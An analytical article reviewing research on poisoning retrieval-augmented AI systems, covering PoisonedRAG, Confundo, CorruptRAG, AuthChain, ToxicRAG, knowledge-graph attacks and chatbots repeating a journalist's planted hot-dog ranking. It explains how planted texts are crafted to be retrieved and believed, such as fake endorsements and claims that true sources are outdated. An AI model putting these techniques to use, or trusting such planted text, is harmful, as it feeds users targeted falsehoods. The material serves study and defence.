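| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless tokens optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Tokens optimised to produce the target answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the target answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false claim (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

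Copies of the question pushed every genuine text out of the context but led to the target answer only 3% of the time. That rate is also a rough control for the whole experiment, because nothing in PaLM 2's context supported the target answer. The researchers had optimised other tokens to produce the target answer, using Vicuna-7B and the method used for jailbreak strings. These failed because the retriever never returned them.

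The false claim alone did much better, because text that answers a question tends to resemble the question. On HotpotQA it met both conditions by itself, taking 99% of the places and succeeding every time, so the copied question added nothing. HotpotQA's questions are long and specific, so any text that answers them probably has to repeat much of their wording.

The instructions included the target question so that they had a fair chance of being retrieved. Their lower success rate seems to be largely because they were retrieved less often. On HotpotQA, where they made up 99% of the retrieved documents, they succeeded 93% of the time.

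### Five false texts in a context of five

If planted texts take 96% of the five places, the model sees an average of 0.2 genuine texts per question. The system's prompt also told the model to answer from the texts provided, and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have given the target answer nearly every time. The 97% result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can fill the context with planted texts, but weak evidence about how a model weighs a false text against a true one.

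To separate the two, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five and measured the success rate again.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one planted text appears among four genuine ones, the attack's success rate falls by roughly half, which is still high for a text outnumbered four to one. The genuine texts didn't always provide strong evidence against the planted one. They were genuine only in that the attacker didn't write them, and some probably didn't contain the true answer, since PaLM 2 got many of these questions wrong even before the attack.

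Retrieving more texts also weakens the attack. When the system retrieved 50 texts (k = 50), planted texts made up about a tenth of the context, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

Planting five texts is also harder than planting one. *DenialRAG* (2026) points out that an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base but not coordinate several edits. Other papers, including *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), design attacks that use a single text per question.

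More elaborate systems were somewhat harder to attack. The black-box attack succeeded 73–87% of the time against Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved texts before or while answering. Their checks are mainly for irrelevant texts, and a planted text is highly relevant. Against an agent that searched the collection in several steps, the rates were 72%, 58% and 52%. Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the agent wrote its own search phrases, so a planted text containing a copy of the user's question was probably a weaker match.

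### Chunks and rewording

In these experiments, each planted text entered the collection unaltered and as a separate entry. Every system except the agent also searched with the exact question the attacker had prepared for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that both assumptions make published attacks look more dangerous than they are.

Real systems usually cut long documents into *chunks* of limited length and store each chunk separately. An attacker who plants a text in a longer document doesn't know where the cuts will fall. Suppose the system cuts every 128 tokens and the planted text is 50 tokens long, about the length of a short question and a 30-word claim. A cut at any of the 49 boundaries between its tokens would split it, so if its position is random, the chance of a split is 49/128, or 38%. A text longer than 128 tokens is always split.

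A cut is particularly harmful to PoisonedRAG's two-part design if it falls between the parts, because it leaves the question in one chunk and the claim in another. On Natural Questions, the question alone succeeded 3% of the time and the claim alone 69%, even with five copies of each. An uncut text still shares its chunk with the surrounding text, which pulls the chunk's embedding away from the question.

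Rewording the question weakens its match with the planted document. "Who holds the position of chief executive at OpenAI?" has the same answer as the original question but a different embedding. In Zou and colleagues' test, GPT-4 reworded each target question five times, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

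Hu and colleagues found much larger losses. They tested four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, on a system that split documents into 128-token chunks and gave the model the top three. By default they planted one text per question. The best of the four attacks, AuthChain, writes a document with a chain of supporting evidence and signs of authority. It succeeded 54% of the time on questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8b (2024) as the language model. Its texts averaged 115 words, or roughly 143 tokens, so a system like this one would nearly always split them. When the researchers also reworded the questions, the earlier attacks lost a further 40–50%, which Hu and colleagues describe elsewhere as about half their effectiveness.

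The difference in set-ups probably explains why one loss was about ten points and the other was half. An attacker with five whole texts has far more chances to match a reworded question than an attacker with a single text that may already be split into pieces.

Confundo, the attack that Hu and colleagues propose, is a small language model (Qwen3-0.6b, with 600 million parameters) trained to write planted texts that survive these conditions. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several texts for a question, software scores them, and the weights shift to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. After scaling the parts to comparable sizes, the score is

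retrieval + generation + average of both over reworded questions − perplexity

The retrieval part combines word overlap with similarity under three embedding models. The generation part is 1 if a stand-in language model gives the target answer when the planted text is its only context. These two parts turn PoisonedRAG's conditions into numbers that training can improve. The last part penalises unnatural text.

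To prepare for chunking, the software also cuts each text at a random point, scores the two pieces separately and trains on the better score. This rewards texts in which at least one piece works alone, wherever the cut falls. One example in the paper is three short sentences that each state the target answer.

In the Harry Potter test where AuthChain reached 54%, Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions with texts of about 31 words. Rewording the questions lowered its success rate by only 7 points. The rate stayed between 86% and 92% when the target system used other language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Confundo's trained model could also write texts for new questions. On a set of news questions, it succeeded on 83% of those it had trained on and 74% of the others.

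Hu and colleagues also removed one part of the training at a time.

| Version of Confundo | Planted text retrieved | Success, Qwen3-8b | Success, Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without the retrieval score | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| Without the generation score | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Without the penalty for unnatural text | 93% | 77% | 72% |
| Without training for chunks and rewording | 91% | 62% | 59% |

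Without training for chunks and rewording, retrieval fell by 9 points and success by 26 to 29. Most of the drop in success must have come after retrieval, presumably because the system fetched a piece of text that no longer contained a usable claim. Without the generation score, retrieval collapsed along with success, so that row doesn't show how a text would perform if it were retrieved well but lacked a persuasive claim.

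The main comparison favours Confundo in one respect, because the target system's retriever was one of the three embedding models used in training. This advantage doesn't seem to explain the result, since retrieval was also nearly perfect with an embedding model not used in training. The lower figures for the earlier attacks are still a better guide to how they would do against an ordinary deployed system than the 90% and above in the original papers. But operators can't rely on chunking for protection, because an attacker can train an attack to withstand it.

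Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could use the same method defensively, by hiding text in a page's code where visitors can't see it, to make the page less useful to systems that copy it without permission. They built a web page for a fictitious academic, and a retrieval system could answer 40 questions from it. After they added hidden text, the system answered 2.

### False entries in a knowledge graph

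Some systems retrieve from a *knowledge graph* instead of ordinary text. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales), and a system answers a question by following a path of triples. For example, it can go from Cardiff to Wales, and then use (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom) to reach the United Kingdom. Anyone can edit some large graphs, including Wikidata.

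In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attack systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph by adding a false link that completes a path to a wrong answer. GPT-4 first proposes five plausible wrong answers to the question. A language model trained on the graph then predicts which relations a system would follow to answer it, say r₁ and then r₂. The attacker follows r₁ from the subject of the question to a real entry e and adds the triple (e, r₂, wrong answer). For a question about where the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot, one false link between Manchester and England is enough to make a system answer "the United Kingdom".

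Both conditions take a different form here. The system retrieves the false triple because it lies on the kind of path needed to answer the question, and the model is more likely to accept the triple's answer if it is the right type, such as a country for a "which country" question. The attacker adds at most 20 triples per question, all built from entries and relations already in the graph, and doesn't need to know the correct answer. Each question's part of the graph had about 4,200 triples on average.

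On 1,628 questions from the WebQSP benchmark, the four systems tested retrieved a false triple for more than 90% of the questions under attack. The effect on the answers varied much more. RoG, which answers with a version of Llama-2-7B (2023) trained on the graph, ranked one of the attacker's five answers first on 43% of questions. The other three systems did so on 14–19%. Zhao and colleagues think that one of these, GCR, resisted better because a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, makes the final choice and can reject an answer that conflicts with what it learned in training.

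The share of questions on which RoG's list of answers matched the correct list exactly fell from 45.8% to 8.9% under the attack, but only to 40.9% when the researchers added random false triples. The drop under attack needs careful interpretation because nearly half of the questions have more than one correct answer, and a single false addition spoils an exact match. RoG still included at least one correct answer on 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. Since the attack only adds triples, the true paths stay in the graph, and RoG often listed the false answer alongside the correct ones.

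### Covering many questions at once

PoisonedRAG's texts affect almost no questions except their targets. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also means an attacker needs 500 planted texts to target 100 questions.

Attackers can design a single text to be retrieved for many questions. A 2023 attack by Zhong, Huang, Wettig and Chen did this before PoisonedRAG, and it is the source of the meaningless tokens that took 99% of the places in the comparison above. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes the attack as changing a passage's tokens to make it more similar to a set of training questions. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), such passages are often also retrieved for questions the attacker never saw, even on other subjects.

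The arithmetic of the dot product helps to explain why this is possible. The average score of a passage P over n questions is

(1/n) Σ f_Q(qᵢ) · f_T(P) = [ (1/n) Σ f_Q(qᵢ) ] · f_T(P)

so a passage that scores well against the *average* question vector scores well on average against all of them. This works best when the questions are alike. Take two similar questions at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A passage of length 1 that points in their average direction scores 0.99 against each. For two unrelated questions at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best average such a passage can reach is 0.71, which may not be enough for the top k.

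This is a reason to sort the target questions into groups first. *UniC-RAG* (2025) does so and optimises a small number of texts together to cover a large and varied set of questions. A survey by Xu and colleagues describes two methods that don't require a list of questions. MIRAGE generates likely questions by simulating different kinds of user, and GASLITE makes a text rank highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 target many or unknown questions, although that count includes attempts to extract private documents.

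A passage can be retrieved for many questions without changing the answers. Zhong and colleagues' passages produced the target answer only 1% of the time, because they contained no claim. A false claim about one company can affect every question it is relevant to, such as whether to invest in the company or work for it, but it can't supply separate false answers to questions about geography and medicine. An attacker who wants to control unrelated answers therefore needs either more texts or an instruction that applies to every question.

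## Why a model accepts one false document over several true ones

When a system retrieved one planted text and four genuine ones, PoisonedRAG still got the target answer on about half of the questions. A false text in that position conflicts with some of the other documents, and often with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) divides such *knowledge conflicts* into three types: the context against the model's memory, documents against one another, and the model's memory against itself, which shows up as different answers to different phrasings of a question. (Memory here means the facts stored in the weights, not the notes that an agent keeps.)

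Often, only a few of the genuine documents retrieved for a question support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini judged the top five texts for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no attack under way. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A single false document may therefore compete with only one or two true ones, plus a few that don't settle the question.

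### Memory, repetition and order

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, set up these conflicts one at a time. They first asked a model a question without any documents and recorded its answer, along with the background it gave in support. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage in support of a different answer. The researchers dropped questions on which the model changed its mind after reading its own background text, since it had no firm memory there. Finally, they asked the question again with a chosen mix of passages, and measured

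memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + contrary answers)

When ChatGPT wrote a passage from scratch that contradicted what the models had memorised, they nearly always followed it if nothing else in the context disagreed. Earlier studies had concluded that models resist contrary evidence, because the models mostly ignored false passages and answered from memory. Those studies had made their passages by swapping names, which leaves clues to the original answer. For example, if London replaces Washington, D.C. in a sentence about the US capital and the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. The table gives the memorisation ratio for three models from 2023 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

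| Passages for the memory answer, and against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

The last row most closely matches an attacker with one document. The model accepted a lone contrary passage only 9–16% of the time, even though the passage was coherent and well written. This suggests that a model usually rejects an ordinary false document when two others agree with its memory, and that an attacker who can plant only one document needs to do more than write it well.

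The models also followed their memory more often on well-known subjects. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio was about 80% for the most popular subjects. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. PaLM 2's ratio was 38.6% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 72.2% when the contrary passage came first, so it favoured the last passage. The effect was stronger in Llama-2-7B (33.3% and 82.8%), while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed. PaLM 2 was also the main model in the PoisonedRAG experiments, so those results may depend partly on the order in which the software listed the texts.

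A fact's popularity is only a rough guide to how firmly a model holds it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) tests how far a contrary context shifts a model's answers on different kinds of fact. The best predictor was whether the fact changes over time or is disputed, and the models' answers shifted *less* on such facts. This is a problem for retrieval systems, because they most need to update facts that change over time.

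Adjusting a single attention head may not reliably control whether a model answers from context or from memory. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some researchers have found heads that promote the context's answer and others that promote the remembered one. But later work cited in *Memory vs. Context?* reports that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

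### Relevance, authority and recency

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which features of a text make a model more likely to accept its answer. They collected real web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave the model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", testing each pair in both orders. They instructed the model to use only those passages, to try to keep its own opinions out of the answer. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

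The researchers then edited the passages and measured the win rates again. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that the copied question at the start of a PoisonedRAG text helps with generation as well as retrieval. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone, which might impress a human reader, had little effect or lowered the win rate slightly. When the models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude Instant, were asked to rate how convincing a passage was, their ratings bore little relation to which passages they actually followed.

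Later experiments found that claimed authority had a large effect. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. They created false documents by replacing the correct answer in genuine ones, then made a second version of each that added an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. The table shows the attack success rate with and without the endorsement as the share of correct documents in the context rises.

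| Correct documents in the context | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

Given three correct documents for every false one, GPT-4o almost never gave the false answer, but it did so nearly half the time when the false document came with an endorsement.

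This probably overstates the effect of authority itself. The plain false documents had a swapped answer in otherwise unchanged text, and the models in Xie and colleagues' study dismissed passages of that kind. The endorsement added new, coherent prose that repeated the target answer and claimed to be recent, so at least four things changed at once. The endorsement also bore directly on the question, whereas a scientific reference in one of Wan and colleagues' passages might support some side point. I suspect this difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

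Chang and colleagues also turned documents that supported the correct answer into *chains of evidence*, which mention every person, place or event in the question and connect them in one argument. With three false documents for every true one, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.7% to 75.7%. A well-connected argument therefore helps a true document as well as a false one, so a system can't treat it as a sign of attack.

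In the experiments in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), helpful evidence raised models' confidence in the right answer, but conflicting evidence tended to leave them with low confidence rather than make them adopt the answer it supported. Lowering confidence would be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack has to give the model a reason to prefer a particular wrong answer.

### Three attacks that use a single document

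*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CorruptRAG, an attack that gives the model a reason to disregard the true documents by calling them outdated. The planted text begins with a copy of the question, then claims that many outdated texts give one answer (the true one) but that the latest data confirm another (the attacker's target). The attacker therefore has to know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system first. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In the other, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the template as about 30 words of ordinary prose, so that the false claim can also affect related questions.

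With one planted text per question and five retrieved texts, the two versions succeeded 84–98% of the time across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, and the three datasets Zou and colleagues used. PoisonedRAG's black-box version, also limited to one planted text, succeeded 52–83% of the time.

The claim about outdated texts seems to make the number of true documents matter less, because each one that contradicts the planted document looks like one of those outdated texts. The researchers tested a defence that gives the model more correct evidence. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut that of CorruptRAG's fixed template only from 97% to 80%. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five also made little difference to CorruptRAG.

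The attack still worked when the researchers deleted "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" from the template, one at a time, so it doesn't depend on any one of these words. The order of the two claims had a moderate effect. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the dismissal of the true answer came first and 88% when it came second.

AuthChain, the attack that Chang and colleagues propose, is designed to make the false answer better supported than the true one, without mentioning the true one. A language model breaks the question down into the information sought, the things named and the relations between them. It then writes a passage supporting the false answer. A second step checks whether the passage leaves out any of these elements and, if so, requests a revision. Another step chooses an institution that would plausibly know the answer and adds its supposed endorsement with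 a recent date.

One AuthChain document per question, placed in the full collections of millions of texts, succeeded 74–90% of the time with six language models, including GPT-4o and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, documents that combined the chain of evidence with the endorsement succeeded on 84% of questions, compared with 54% for the chain alone and 47% for the endorsement alone. Some of the gain from combining them comes from retrieval, because the system found the complete document for 91% of questions but the endorsement alone for only 68%.

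These tests overstate the attack's effectiveness. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, any reply that contained the target answer counted as a success. When three rounds of related conversation preceded the question, the success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because evidence for the true answer had already come up. Rewording the questions lowered AuthChain's success rate by at most 6 points, but every document was added to the collection whole. Hu and colleagues, who also split documents into chunks, found AuthChain much less effective.

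*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined the two approaches. Its planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and attributes the target answer to a list of institutions, 15 by default. For a question about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document acknowledges that older cast lists named Greg Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed an error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. If a stand-in model doesn't give the target answer after reading the document, the attacker's model revises the document up to twice.

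Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each dataset, using four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (two versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). They had a DeepSeek chat model judge whether each reply adopted the target answer, whereas Chang and colleagues had only searched replies for it. The DeepSeek model had also written the planted documents, so it was not an independent judge.

 

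However, the collections were tiny. The system searched only the passages that the datasets link to the 100 questions and all 100 planted documents.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passages in the collection | 115–127 | 200 | 9,139 |
| Planted documents as a share of the collection | 44–47% | 33% | 1% |
| Questions for which the system retrieved any planted document | 100% | 100% | 66% |
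| Attack success rate, four models | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| Llama-3-8B, main test → later test | 88% → 71% | 80% → 70% | 62% → 56% |

On Natural Questions, the collection had little more than one clean passage per question, so texts about other subjects filled the remaining places in the top five. Planted documents took 47% of those places, although the attacker had written only one for each question. The success rate of 86–91% is therefore weak evidence of how one false document would do against several true ones. The MS-MARCO figures are lower but in one way more impressive, because if an attack can succeed only when the system retrieves a planted document, the models gave the target answer in more than 90% of those cases.

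ToxicRAG matched or beat four other attacks in every comparison, by up to 11 percentage points. That ranking is uncertain because two tests with nominally the same settings, compared in the last row of the table, differ by 6 to 17 points. Each test was run only once, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different runs may have used different questions. CorruptRAG's fixed template also succeeded only 47–58% of the time on Natural Questions here, compared with 89–97% in its own study, which used other models and another retriever.

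It is also unclear which part of the story makes the attack succeed. Success hardly changed when the researchers asked for between 5 and 25 institutions, and the first draft achieved most of the effect without any revision. They did not test versions of the document without the invented events or without the institutions.

### A true update and a false one in the same words

Making a model more sceptical of documents that contradict what it knows, the obvious defence against these attacks, would also make it more likely to reject true corrections. Suppose a model trained before September 2026 remembers Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple and Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI. It retrieves two announcements that are identical except for the names. One correctly reports that John Ternus has replaced Cook at Apple, and the other falsely reports that Cook has replaced Altman at OpenAI.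 A system that always follows its documents will be wrong about OpenAI, and one that always follows its memory will be wrong about Apple.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice as a problem in Bayesian probability:

odds that the document is right = prior odds × P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | document wrong)

The prior odds reflect how often a system's documents are right when they disagree with the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's carefully edited handbook is right in 95 out of 100 such cases, which makes the prior odds 19 to 1. For anonymous web posts, the figure might be 20 out of 100, or 1 to 4. The two announcements have the same wording, so the wording is no evidence of which one is true, and the fraction on the right is 1. A system should therefore accept both announcements if it found them in the handbook, which would make it wrong about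 OpenAI, and reject both if it found them in web posts, which would leave it out of date on Apple.

Better evidence can resolve the conflict. If Apple's website confirms the appointment, and such a confirmation is 40 times as likely for a true announcement as for a false one, the odds that the web post is true rise from 1:4 to 10:1. An endorsement inside the document is much weaker evidence. It counts only to the extent that true documents contain such endorsements more often than false ones, and an attacker can add as many as they like.

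Some existing methods compare the model's answer probabilities with and without the document and use the difference to decide how closely to follow the document. In the example, that difference could be equally large for Apple and OpenAI. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested thirteen methods with two language models on a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the context, which may be right, missing, wrong or mixed. The difference was larger when the context was wrong, but it was the same whether or not the model's own knowledge was right. A method that follows the context more closely as the difference grows will therefore follow it most closely when it is wrong. Fixed rules that favour one source also did worse than weighing the two. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) similarly criticises current methods for leaning towards either context or memory without adapting to the case.

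Relying on the model's memory instead is also unsafe. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of the PopQA questions correctly without documents, so in many of their tests the passage that contradicted the model was true.

### How far newer models resist

Stronger models may be harder to fool with a document that merely asserts a false answer. *DenialRAG* suggests that they may check retrieved claims against their memory more actively. GPT-4o's result in Chang and colleagues' test fits this, since plain false documents succeeded only 2.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the test. But when the false document came with an endorsement, the rate for GPT-4o was 46.1%, which suggests that the model is less resistant to a false claim when it is given a reason to believe it. DenialRAG's own attack exploits this by naming the true answer and immediately giving a reason to reject it.

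In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests on medical exam questions, a bare assertion about which option was correct misled GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, far more often than fabricated evidence did. The assertion may have worked like an answer key, which there is little reason to doubt in an exam. The context also contained no true documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would follow one false document over several true ones.

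*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) seems at first to offer the missing comparison. Thornton put planted documents alongside five harmless documents in the context of five models and reported the following success rates.

| Model | Attack success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
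| Llama 4 Instruct | 93.3% | 93.3% |

But the documents planted in these attacks contain instructions, such as how to disable a company's login checks, rather than false facts. The target question is how to get past those checks. An attack succeeds if the reply contains usable instructions, which software judges from patterns and from words shared with the planted text. This mostly measures whether a model passes on harmful advice to someone who asked for it. A model that refuses every such request could still repeat a planted falsehood to an honest user, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

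The differences between models are also less certain than they appear from the percentages. Each model faced only 15 scenarios, so GPT-5.3's lead over GPT-4o is a single scenario, and GPT-5.3 ran at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as compromised in nine scenarios, yet a separate model that judged the replies found a safety violation in only one of them.

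## False pages on the open web and the chatbots that repeat them

In the retrieval experiments so far, the attacker added texts to a fixed collection. Many chatbots and search engines instead look up pages on the live web when a user asks a question. Anyone can publish a page without the operator's permission, but the attacker has less influence over whether the system fetches it.

According to Google's guide for website owners, AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) and a related feature called AI Mode both use retrieval-augmented generation, with Google's ordinary search ranking as the retriever. Google must first have indexed a page (stored it in the database it searches) and consider it eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract. The page then competes with everything else Google has indexed on the subject. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, a planted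 text only had to resemble the question to be retrieved. Google says its ranking also favours high-quality pages and that other systems block spam.

The attacker doesn't control the search query either. Google's model may turn one question into several searches, which the company calls *query fan-out*. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Copying the user's question into a page is therefore less useful. The same was probably true when Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that wrote its own searches.

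The attacker also can't control the competing pages, which can change at any time. If a false story about a well-known company starts to spread, news organisations may publish corrections within hours, and those corrections compete for the same places in the search results. The attack is much easier on a subject that nobody else has written about.

### Data voids

A *data void* is a subject on which little reliable text exists, so a few false pages dominate the search results. The idea comes from research on search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that use them. If the best pages the retriever can find are all false, the model's only evidence against them is what it learned in training.

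The PoisonedRAG attack worked best when planted texts filled the whole context. An attacker would have to outrank many genuine pages to achieve this on a well-covered subject, but in a data void, a single planted page may be the only relevant text.

Some voids exist because the subject is too new, local or trivial for anyone to have written about it. Others exist only in some languages. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, describes a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found and summarised the Turkish text for him, but a person searching in English would have struggled to find it.

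An attacker can also create a void by inventing something, such as a product, a study or a contest, because nobody else will have written about it.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his own low-traffic website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. The others on the list were real journalists who had given permission and some invented ones. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

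Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini chatbot and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating Germain's claims, the technology site Futurism reports. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them. The chatbots occasionally noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, which seemed to stop this. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that when he contacted the companies, they replied that they already knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it.

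The experiment is good evidence that the article caused the answers, because Germain had made up the championship and the chatbots had no other source for it. It is also good evidence that a single page on an obscure website can supply a false answer within a day.

However, Germain's result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. He chose a subject that hardly anyone searches for, and no genuine page could contradict him, so the result is weak evidence of whether a chatbot would repeat a false page when several true ones contradict it. Claude's result is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have rejected the article as unreliable, or its search may not have returned it.

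Germain also published an article about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, with invented officers. While interviewing him, the presenter of the Scientific American podcast searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview described two of these officers as real. Someone other than Germain therefore received the false answer, and the trick worked on a second subject, although this was also a data void.

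Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider came closest to testing what happens when false claims compete. She published an article that put her first in a later hot-dog contest, but the system she was trying to fool still named Germain. By then, his claim had also appeared in several blog posts and a BBC article that said it was untrue. He thinks this is probably why the system chose him. If Germain is right, a report that exposes a false claim can make it more prominent, at least when the chatbot gives too little weight to the report's conclusion.

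### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain ran his experiment because Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that businesses were using the same method. A company publishes a list of the best products in a category and puts its own at the top. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, gives the example of an article on the best waterproof shoes for 2026 that lists the company's brand above five others. He says Google and ChatGPT are both likely to cite such a page.

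Chatha also showed that Google's AI answer about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey used press releases published through paid distribution services. Germain found answers about a medical product that relied on a company's fake study, and financial advice taken from sponsored content.

The fake study is targeted misinformation because it makes false claims to produce a particular answer. A company that calls its own shoes the best is expressing a biased opinion rather than targeted misinformation, and the opinion may be correct. An attack success rate is therefore hard to define for recommendations, since there is often no true answer to compare them with.

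Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's self-ranking list in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product in a category. This suggests that the practice is common, but a citation doesn't show that the page changed the recommendation. If ChatGPT would have recommended the company just as often without the list, because independent reviews praise the company, the list had no effect.

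Comparing results with and without the list is difficult on the live web because rankings and other pages change between tests. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the competing passages themselves. However, their questions had yes-or-no answers, and a model choosing among ten products may respond to different features.

Attempts to appear more often in AI answers are known as *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) or answer engine optimisation. Google tells website owners to ignore several popular techniques, including breaking pages into small pieces, rewriting them for AI and arranging inauthentic mentions on other sites. It says these are unnecessary or less helpful than they seem, but its guide gives no measurements, and Google has an interest in discouraging manipulation. The examples from Germain and Chatha suggest that even crude methods could work on some subjects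 in early 2026.

Users are less likely to notice a biased source in an AI answer than in a list of links. Someone who reads a ranking on a company's website can see who wrote it, but an AI summary may present the same ranking as if it came from Google or OpenAI. Germain cites research that found people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it. Even those who click may find that the source doesn't support the answer. NPR describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews.

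### Google's spam policy

Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification that the existing rules also apply to AI responses in Google Search. An earlier version defined spam as content designed to rank highly by deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems. The current version also covers attempts to manipulate AI responses. Google may lower an offending site's ranking or remove it from the results.

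The change may be smaller than it sounds, because AI Overviews depended on the ordinary search ranking, and the rules already banned manipulating that ranking. But it makes clear that the rules cover a page like Germain's, which might not rank highly for any popular search but can still supply an AI answer. The trade publication Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google also warned against buying or manipulating citations in AI search, and had earlier warned against self-serving lists.

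The policy mainly covers methods, such as hidden text and pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings. Google can often detect these without deciding whether a claim is true. But a single well-written false article may use none of them. Google would then have to infer that its author meant to deceive people or manipulate the results, which is much harder from one page than from thousands.

Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners use hidden text against unauthorised copying. Owners who try this might also lose search traffic, because Google prohibits hidden text whose only purpose is to manipulate search engines.

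The policy also covers only Google Search. It doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose chatbot repeated the same false claim, and it affects Google's separate Gemini chatbot at most indirectly, through the search results Gemini uses.

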